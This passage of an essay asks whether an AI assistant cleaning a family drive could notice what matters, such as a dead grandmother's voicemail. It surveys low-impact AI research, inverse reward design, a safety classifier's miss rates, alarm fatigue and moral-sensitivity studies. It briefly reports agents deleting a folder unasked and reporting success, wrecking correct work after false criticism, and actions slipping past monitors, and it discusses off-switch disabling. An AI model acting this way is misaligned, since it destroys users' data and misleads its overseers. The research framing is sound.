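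There is good evidence that warning signs that ignore values help. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often damaged their own correct work after they were falsely told it was wrong. A gate that held back destructive actions until the agent cited evidence, or the user confirmed a second time, cut this damage by about 72%. The gate needed no information about why anyone wanted the work.

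But an easy-to-spot warning sign doesn't help if the agent never checks for it. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions jumped from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier Google model, deleted it all without asking and reported success.

In most work, irreversible actions are also rare enough that an assistant can ask before each one. According to Cosmic, a software company summarizing Anthropic's research, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. But when the assistant is cleaning up a full drive, nearly everything it does is a deletion.

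Deciding whether an action is reversible can itself be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with suggestions from an AI, only 75 matched. Of the rest, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But some disagreements were substantive, such as whether to count the possibility that an outsider had already seen a change.

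Whether an action has been undone can also depend on what people want back. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone restores the original. The file is exactly as it was before the agent's edit, but the colleague's paragraph is gone.

Their work also suggests avoiding some of the detection problem by saving a copy first. A hundred voicemails of 2 MB each take up only 200 MB, so the assistant could keep them all and still free 50 GB. For small files, this protects the family better than any detector, and the assistant doesn't have to know what the files mean.

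Copies don't solve every problem. Large files are what fill a drive, and a full drive has no room for copies of them. A trash folder that empties after 30 days doesn't help if the family first looks for the voicemail two years later. Copies also can't undo a disclosure. If the assistant emails an old love letter to the wrong cousin, the cousin will still remember it after the email is deleted.

### What the agent could still achieve

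Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure, *attainable utility preservation*. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. So if an action changes how well an agent could pursue many different goals, it probably also affects whatever people really want. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but keeps track of. The penalty for action a in situation s is

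Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for its task, λ sets how cautious it is, and Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose a robot could score 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 7, 6 and 5 after knocking over a shelf. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so with λ at the researchers' default of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.13 points. The improvement on the third goal adds to the penalty too. The designers penalize gains to discourage the robot from disabling its own off switch, which would let it achieve more on nearly every goal.

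Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. With 30 random goals, an agent that planned ahead passed all five tests in small grid worlds, and as few as five goals could be enough. It reached its target without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In the off-switch test, where it could reach the target only by disabling the switch, it let itself be shut down. Nobody had told it that any of this mattered. An earlier version of relative reachability failed two of the tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with the same design choices.

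Warning signs that ignore values are the defenders' best answer to the salience objection. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* suggests that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than ensuring it learns that goal, and calls this a "minimalistic form of value alignment". *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* (2020) found that a single auxiliary goal, which a program learned without human guidance, was enough to reduce side effects in larger simulated worlds.

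On the shared drive, though, deleting the voicemail would barely change how well the agent could achieve random goals. Suppose each goal gives every possible state of the drive a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach any state by deleting files. With just 20 files there are about a million states, and the best one scores around 0.999999. Deleting one file puts half of them out of reach, but the best remaining score is, on average, only about a millionth lower. With 40,000 files, the difference is far too small to matter. The effect was probably noticeable in the crate example because that world had so few states that losing some of them made a real difference.

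More realistic goals have the same weakness, because the assistant can sort photos or answer email just as well without the voicemail. The goal "play the grandmother's voice when someone asks" would detect the loss, but somebody would have to think of it. For harder settings, Turner and colleagues speculate that designers should choose goals that are "somewhat task-relevant". A factory robot that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets would avoid disturbing anything relevant to those tasks. This is a sensible way to choose goals, and it draws on what people in factories care about.

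*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that these measures can also miss a bystander's loss of influence, because they track the agent's own options or which states are possible at all. If the assistant moves old letters into a folder that the father can open but the daughter can't, she loses access to them. The penalty is close to zero, because every letter still exists and the assistant can fetch it.

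*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a variant that relies less on chance. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scoring functions that designers choose, and it makes the agent more cautious after it causes a loss. Both choosing the scores and defining a loss therefore draw on knowledge of values.

### No important difference

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a more extreme danger in mind, a superintelligent AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. They give the AI the goal

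U = u − μR

where u is its task, R is its impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. The impact is the expected difference between the world with the AI and the world in which nobody ever switched it on.

Every action changes the world slightly, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these, even if nobody had predicted how. Deleting the voicemail would disturb none of them. Missing such a deletion doesn't matter in a safeguard against a paperclip maximizer, but it makes the measure a poor guide to when an AI should ask.

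Another of their measures treats an action as low in impact if later observers couldn't tell whether it had happened. Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had little impact. But deleting a voicemail that everyone has forgotten also leaves almost no trace, so the measure would probably treat that as low in impact too.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their approach doesn't ignore values completely. They say their real aim is "no important impact", and that designers must choose the variables with care. For a version that checks the AI's effect on many possible sets of preferences, they suggest including more or less everything humans may care about, perhaps by having an AI draw up the list. The obvious way to set μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful, but they warn that the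 AI might go straight from useless to dangerous. Six years later, in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still described low impact as hard to formalize.

### Lava

An AI can also look for things that nobody considered when setting its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a scoring rule so that a robot will reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the rule on a map with no lava, because lava hasn't occurred to her. When the robot later encounters lava, her rule, taken literally, gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

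Inverse reward design treats Alice's rule as evidence about what she wants, given where she tested it:

P(rule | true goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value is how well the rule's behavior on the test map serves the true goal, and β is how good a designer the robot thinks Alice is. Suppose her true goal could give lava −100, 0 or +100 points. All three lead to the same behavior on a map without lava, so her rule fits each of them equally well. The robot can conclude that it can't learn anything about lava from the rule. It then plans for the worst of the goals still plausible and drives around the lava.

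In the experiment, the test map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the new map was lava. The robot had a sensor reading for lava in the easier version, but in the harder one it had only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, none of which stood for lava. It still avoided the lava when Alice's rule used those numbers directly. It did worse when a program first classified every patch as dirt, grass or target, since the program could mistake lava for the target.

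This method could work for the voicemail. Suppose the designers tested their assistant on a hundred practice drives, none of which held a recording of someone who had died. When the assistant finds that the speaker on this recording has died, it can tell that its instructions were never tested on such a case. The death might be irrelevant or it might matter enormously, so the assistant asks, which it can do without knowing anything about grief.

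It does need to know that the speaker has died, and to treat this as a separate feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real problems don't come with indicators for what matters. They write that if the robot had recorded the ground only as color values, probably none of the goals it considered would have matched the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes a list of features, either written by hand or learned by another program. An assistant that describes recordings only by size, age and format would find nothing new about the voicemail.

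Another problem, raised by Krakovna and colleagues, is that the method assumes the designers' rule is correct in the situations where they tested it. Suppose one practice drive did contain a dead relative's last message, the assistant deleted it, and nobody noticed. The assistant would then have evidence that deleting such messages is fine.

New things can also be good or irrelevant, but the cautious robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Every family's drive has file formats, programs and names that no practice drive contained, and a cautious assistant might treat them all as possible dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

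### What the designers have to choose

To make these signs useful, designers have to choose weights, auxiliary goals, variables or features. If they base those choices on what people care about, they have given the AI knowledge of values without calling it that.

Defenders can accept this and still reply that the designers need very little such knowledge. The designers don't have to know anything about this family, or how to weigh a voicemail against disk space. The random goals worked in the grid worlds without anyone choosing them.

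I find this convincing for damage that interferes with many goals at once. A broken machine or a stolen password is bad for almost any plan, so designers can detect it with nearly any list of goals. The voicemail matters for a reason unrelated to most other goals, so designers need to have thought of that reason or a similar one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks what Claude Code, the company's programming agent, is about to do. The classifier looks for irreversible and destructive actions, and it also has more than twenty default rules about things programmers care about, such as secrets and shared systems. It still let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

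In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The father has asked for files to be deleted, so a similar classifier might well conclude that he had agreed to lose the voicemail.

### Flagging generously

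If no sign is reliable, designers could have the assistant ask whenever there is the slightest reason to. Suppose it faces 10,000 choices, of which 10 matter. A detector that catches 95% of the choices that matter and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest sounds excellent. It raises

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real flags

0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 false alarms

That makes 509 questions, of which fewer than 2% are about something that matters.

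Anthropic has published error rates for its classifier, which first applies a quick filter and then reasons carefully about whatever the filter flags. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 choices:

| Detector | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Anthropic's quick filter (catches 93.4%, wrongly flags 8.5%) | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
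| Anthropic's full check (catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4%) | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

The careful second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. To catch 95% of dangerous actions and be right about half of its flags, a detector could wrongly flag only one harmless action in a thousand.

### What people do with frequent questions

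Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors on 77 beds recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, or over 1,000 per bed per day. Nurses with research training checked more than 12,000 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the share of these that were correct ranged from 3.3% to 68.7%, depending on the rhythm.

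The result is *alarm fatigue*, in which staff who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them and more likely to miss one that matters. According to *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses*, the body that accredits American hospitals linked 98 incidents and 80 deaths between 2009 and 2012 to alarm fatigue. These figures show that the problem can be deadly, but not how much each additional false alarm reduces people's attention.

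Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the AI agent's requests for permission. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only 2% of requests were worth refusing, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

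Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from fatigue. It is just as worrying that most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, because asking less often would not have been enough to fix that.

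If the father did no better than the testers, he would catch about 1.3 of the 9.5 real flags among the generous detector's 509. Suppose a second detector catches only 60% of what matters but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest. He would get 16 questions, six of them real. If the short list let him read carefully enough to catch 90% of the real ones, he would catch more than five, about four times as many as with the generous detector, even though the second detector misses more.

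The 90% is a guess, but people seem to look harder at some questions than at others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of its requests for permission. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with. They also describe what the agent is trying to do, while a request for permission often shows only a command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 reports, people let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, they approved something without enough information to understand it.

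One response is to let a classifier decide, as Anthropic has done by default for many customers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant approvals, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of dangerous commands. With this approach, the AI also no longer asks about most choices and has to judge for itself what the user would mind.

According to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, false alarms in hospitals come mainly from monitor settings that don't fit the patient's condition, and nurses can reduce them by adjusting the settings for each patient. An assistant could likewise ask fewer pointless questions if it knew more about the family.

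Better wording would also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, and it suggests that each prompt show whether the action can be undone. That would be useful to a programmer, since few of an agent's actions are permanent. In a clean-up, the father would see "this can't be undone" on nearly every question and soon stop reading it. He would probably pause at "this may be your only recording of someone who has died", but the assistant could write that only if it had some idea that such recordings matter to people.

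## How well do people and language models notice what matters morally?

To warn the father that he may be about to lose his only recording of someone who has died, the assistant has to notice why the recording matters. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well people notice such things, and researchers have recently given language models similar tests. Several of these studies measure noticing and deciding separately, so they can show whether the two skills are correlated and which is harder for models.

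### Noticing and judging in people

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behavior into four components. *Moral sensitivity* is noticing that what you do could affect other people. *Moral judgment* is working out which option is right. *Moral motivation* is caring enough to put that option ahead of your other goals, and *moral character* is persisting in carrying it out. Bebeau (2008) explains in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* that Rest thought even well-meaning people could fail at any of these. Moral sensitivity corresponds closely to detecting a problem, and moral judgment to resolving it.

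Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, illustrates a failure of sensitivity with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose gas tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. A recall coordinator at Ford had all the facts he needed, including photographs of a burned Pinto in which several people had died, but he voted not to recall the car. He later wrote that concern for people's well-being had kept him awake at night when he started the job, but that thinking about their lives gradually became a detached routine.

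In one of the oldest tests of moral sensitivity, dental students listen to a recorded conversation between a dentist and a patient, then take over the dentist's part. Researchers score whether the student notices issues such as whether the patient can afford the treatment or understands their condition, but not how good the student's solution is. To measure moral judgment, researchers often use a questionnaire in which people read dilemmas, decide what the main character should do, and rank the considerations that bear on the decision.

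Jordan reports the correlation between the two scores in a 1985 study of dental students. It was 0.51 for first-year students and 0.24 for third-years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The third-year figure is low enough that it could be due to chance. Random errors in the tests lower such correlations, but probably not by enough to hide a close relationship, since students who took the sensitivity test twice got fairly similar scores (a correlation of 0.69). In a 2007 dissertation that Bebeau describes, Di You gave 120 dental students tests of all four of Rest's components and found correlations between 0.004 and 0.26.

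People can be good at noticing moral problems and bad at solving them, and the plan for a modest AI needs this combination. Bebeau describes 41 dentists whom a licensing board sent for ethics instruction. Eight had provided specialist treatment below a specialist's standard, and all eight had acceptable scores for sensitivity but low scores for judgment. An assistant with the same profile might handle the shared drive well if it asked the family instead of relying on its own judgment.

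The weak correlations don't show that noticing is easier, though. If the two skills are nearly independent, there will also be people who judge well once somebody points out a problem but seldom notice one themselves.

Third-year dental students scored higher on sensitivity than first-years, which suggests that knowing the field helps people notice moral issues. But that knowledge may not be enough. In a study of medical students that Jordan reviews, students in later years listed more of the technical issues in a case, but third-years listed no more ethical issues than first-years.

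### Familiar stories and new ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested five moral skills separately in *Discerning What Matters*. For the voicemail, they would ask a respondent to identify the features that matter (for example, that the speaker has died), divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one matters, reach an overall conclusion, and say what else they would want to know.

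In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short moral stories from published studies, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, three at weighing them, one at explaining them, one at reaching clear conclusions, and four at spotting missing information. No model did significantly worse than the public at any of these tasks.

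The researchers suspected that the stories had made it much easier to notice what mattered morally. The writer of such a story leaves out most irrelevant details, uses words like "steal" and "lie" that reveal what is at stake, and usually presents the situation as a dilemma. The father does the same when he asks about Grandma's last voicemail.

So they prepared 12 new stories that no model could have seen in training. They chose 30 accounts from a collection of 351 unpublished ones and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then picked the best 12. This time 586 people compared the answers, including some by professional philosophers.

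The table shows how often assessors would prefer each model's list of relevant features to the public's, converted from the researchers' estimates:

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
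| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

On the new stories, no model did better than the public at identifying which features matter morally, and three did worse. Two of those three, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public at explaining why features matter or at reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the public at any of the five skills.

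The models kept up with people at reaching conclusions but fell behind at noticing, the opposite of what one would expect if noticing were much easier than deciding.

That result is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because the experiment compares models with people and doesn't test which of the two tasks is harder. Kilov and colleagues point out that someone who comes across an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. If people find noticing that easy, a model could be further behind people at noticing than at deciding, even if noticing is the easier task for the model too.

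The scores for conclusions may also overstate the models' ability. Each respondent reasoned from their own list of features, and assessors judged the reasons in light of that list. A model that overlooked the most important feature could therefore still argue well from the others. On the shared drive, an assistant might explain very well why an old, unnamed audio file can be deleted, yet have missed the feature that matters most. The researchers acknowledge that the sequence of questions makes each skill hard to isolate, and suggest giving everyone the same starting material at each stage.

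They list other limitations. Assessors may have reacted to differences in writing style. Unlike the dental studies, the experiments weren't designed to show whether a model that is good at one skill tends to be good at another. Each experiment used only 12 stories, all about everyday relations between people. Assessors also agreed only moderately. On average, 73% of those who compared the same two answers to the new stories preferred the same one. With eight or nine assessors per comparison, choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%.

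The researchers also compared the models with the best of several answers from the public for each story, which is a demanding comparison. Besides lacking cues, the new stories differed from the published ones because the models may have been trained on the published stories or discussions of them. The second experiment also had different lay respondents, and most of its assessors lived in Britain, while most assessors in the first lived in North America. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop.

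### More clutter, newer models

A follow-up by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gives a more optimistic picture. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 moral stories that GPT-5.4 wrote. Human grading would have been slow and expensive, and using another model to grade the answers would have meant assuming that it already had the skill they were testing.

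The researchers instead checked whether a model's answers stayed the same when they added things that shouldn't matter. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a story, then did so again with irrelevant details in the story, an unrelated chat before it, or a short anecdote that was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.

To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate program to represent each feature's meaning as a series of numbers. Features with similar meanings get similar numbers, and two with identical numbers score 1. The researchers matched each feature with the closest one on the other list and averaged the scores. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models. Matching lists from 500 pairs of unrelated stories gave each model a floor between 0.57 and 0.69. These models all stayed well above their own floors with every kind of clutter. A very small model, Qwen2.5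 0.5B, fell to around the floor or below it with several kinds, which shows that the method can detect failures.

The clutter often changed how many features a model listed. The researchers think the models were mostly dividing the same content differently, but they can't rule out moral differences that their score is too coarse to detect.

An average can also hide one serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a plain story. After the researchers add clutter to the story, nine of the features reappear with a similarity of 0.87. The tenth is missing, so its closest match is an unrelated feature with a similarity of 0.60. The average is still 0.84, well within the range the models achieved. If the missing feature is that the speaker has died, an assistant working from the new list would have no reason to ask about the voicemail.

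Stable answers can also be wrong. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could seem stable by giving the same generic answer every time. The floor helps detect the most extreme version of this, because a model that answered "honesty, fairness and harm" to everything would score just as high on unrelated stories. It can't help detect a model that overlooks the same feature with and without the clutter. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on plain stories, and they recommend occasionally checking the answers themselves.

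The 2026 stories also kept the kind of cue that the 2025 experiment had removed. The researchers scored each story with a dictionary of morally charged words, rejected those that scored too low, and favored the clearest examples of the rest. The stories were therefore more like the father's question about Grandma's last voicemail than like an audio file named with a string of digits. The two studies don't contradict each other, because clutter may no longer distract good models much, but the follow-up doesn't show how well they notice what matters when the wording gives no hint.

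Irrelevant details can also affect what a model decides. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) wrote the anecdotes that MORPH-1K later reused, adapting them from a psychological database. They put the anecdotes before moral questions and recorded what the model chose, without asking it to list relevant features. Some questions were clear-cut, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these questions, Llama 3.2 3B became over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant anecdote, such as one about a foul smell.

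That was the largest effect, and it occurred in a very small model. For GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, many of the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to the anecdotes. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Together, the two studies provide tentative evidence that noticing what matters morally is easier than deciding what to do, as the claim predicts. The same anecdotes changed models' decisions but left their lists of relevant features mostly unchanged. However, the studies used different models, and the ones whose decisions changed most were small. Running both tests on the same models would show whether anecdotes really affect noticing less than deciding.

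### Noticing without being asked

Unlike a model instructed to list every morally relevant feature, the assistant on the family's shared drive is told only to free 50 GB. Nothing in its instructions prompts it to look for such features.

Psychologists have the same problem when they test people, and Jordan records whether participants in each test were told what it measured. The dental students knew their test measured ethical sensitivity. In another study, people watched a TV news story about a hit-and-run and were then interviewed, they thought, about their opinions of TV news. On average, they mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues and 1.7 of the 6 stakeholders that the researchers had identified. They may have noticed more than they mentioned, but an assistant that notices a problem without mentioning it doesn't help either. The members of the public who did better than some models on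 the new stories might have noticed much less if nobody had asked them to look.

Large consequences seem to help people notice moral issues. In a study of professionals who gather information about their companies' competitors, participants thought the subject was business decisions, and they were more likely to recognize a moral issue when the potential consequences were greater. Using words like "integrity" and "misrepresentation" to describe the situation had no significant effect, though Jordan suggests the words may have been too weak to change how people saw it. An AI that noticed problems this way might do well when the potential harm is large and obvious. Deleting the voicemail would have serious consequences for one family, but nothing in the file's name or size reveals them.

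Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three scenarios set in the middle of a job, which is somewhat closer to an assistant's work. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review before intervening, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals spill. The researchers count both acting and waiting for a person as defensible, and they wanted to know whether the agent chose consistently.

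Researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and numbers but different wording. They also varied how much was at stake and ran each combination 100 times. For eight of the nine models, the wording alone changed how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest difference was 99 points, so the model almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another.

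The models did respond to the stakes, usually in a consistent direction. In a scenario with a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension. So a model can respond sensibly to the stakes overall while its choice in a particular case still depends heavily on wording. An assistant with this weakness might ask about the voicemail if the father wrote "free up 50 GB" but not if he wrote "get me 50 GB back".

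Libert and colleagues acknowledge that three scripted scenarios are a small sample and less realistic than open-ended work. Each script also leads the agent to a single decision and makes the conflict plain, so the test shows how models respond to a dilemma that has been pointed out to them. The earlier case of Gemini 3 Flash, which deleted a whole folder without asking, is closer to a test of whether a model notices a problem unprompted. But its instructions were abrupt and obviously destructive, while the request to clean up the family's drive is ordinary.

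A more direct test would hide something important in a long, routine task. Researchers could put someone's last voicemail among 40,000 files, along with emails that reveal who left it, and tell an assistant to free 50 GB. They would count how often it asked about the recording and how many other questions it asked. In a second condition, they would show the assistant the recording and the emails and ask what to do with the file. If it usually gave the right answer in the second condition but seldom asked in the first, noticing would be the harder part for that model. The researchers would have to vary what they hid, since developers could easily train a model to look for voicemails.

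### What models have already learned

Defenders of the plan can reply that language models already have the knowledge they need, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about families, promises, losses and regrets. Any leading model can explain why someone would treasure the last recording of a dead parent. According to the weak version of the salience objection, noticing what matters requires broad knowledge of what people care about. Even if that is true, nobody has to write that knowledge down or teach it to the assistant separately.

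This is a good answer to the practical worry that values are too hard to teach, but it doesn't show that noticing takes little knowledge. A fluent speaker hears a grammatical mistake instantly, but only after years of exposure to the language. Training on human writing likewise gives a model a great deal of knowledge beforehand, which makes detection easy.

How much this matters depends on why someone wanted an AI that knew little about values. If they wanted it because nobody could specify values, the training data has removed much of the difficulty. If they wanted to stop the AI from acting on values of its own, as in Max Harms's proposal, the reply can still work, because an AI can know what people care about without pursuing it, just as a translator can understand a client's religion without practicing it. But designers would then have to ensure that the AI used its knowledge to decide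 when to ask, rather than to settle the question itself, which is a different task from keeping the AI ignorant.

A model that learns from human writing that people treasure such recordings also learns that they nearly always want to keep them. So an assistant that knows enough to notice the voicemail can usually guess the right answer too. It would still have good reason to ask in unusual cases, for example if the father found the recording too painful to keep. But what models learn from human writing doesn't by itself make detection much easier than resolution.

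Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule, such as a rule against killing, would bring some benefit. The researchers then changed one thing at a time by spelling out the benefit, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with members of the reader's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, so they had learned that these features matter.

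The models didn't respond to these changes quite as people do. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when family was involved, by about 12 points, and least when the researchers spelled out the benefit, by about 8. On average, the order was reversed for the models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas also didn't necessarily respond to the same changes. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely when the change concerned benefits or suffering.

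An assistant that only needs to ask can tolerate some mismatch, because it needs only a rough idea of the stakes. But if it gives too little weight to family ties, it will underestimate the value of asking about the grandmother's message. The survey was small, and the differences between people's three shifts could partly be chance. Not every model fit the average pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was more sensitive to suffering and family ties than to benefits.

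Even if the assistant matched people's general concerns perfectly, it would still have to learn about this particular grandmother from the family's files and use what it knows at the right moment. Models sometimes fail to apply knowledge they have. The math specialist, for example, could solve problems but not find mistakes in other solutions.
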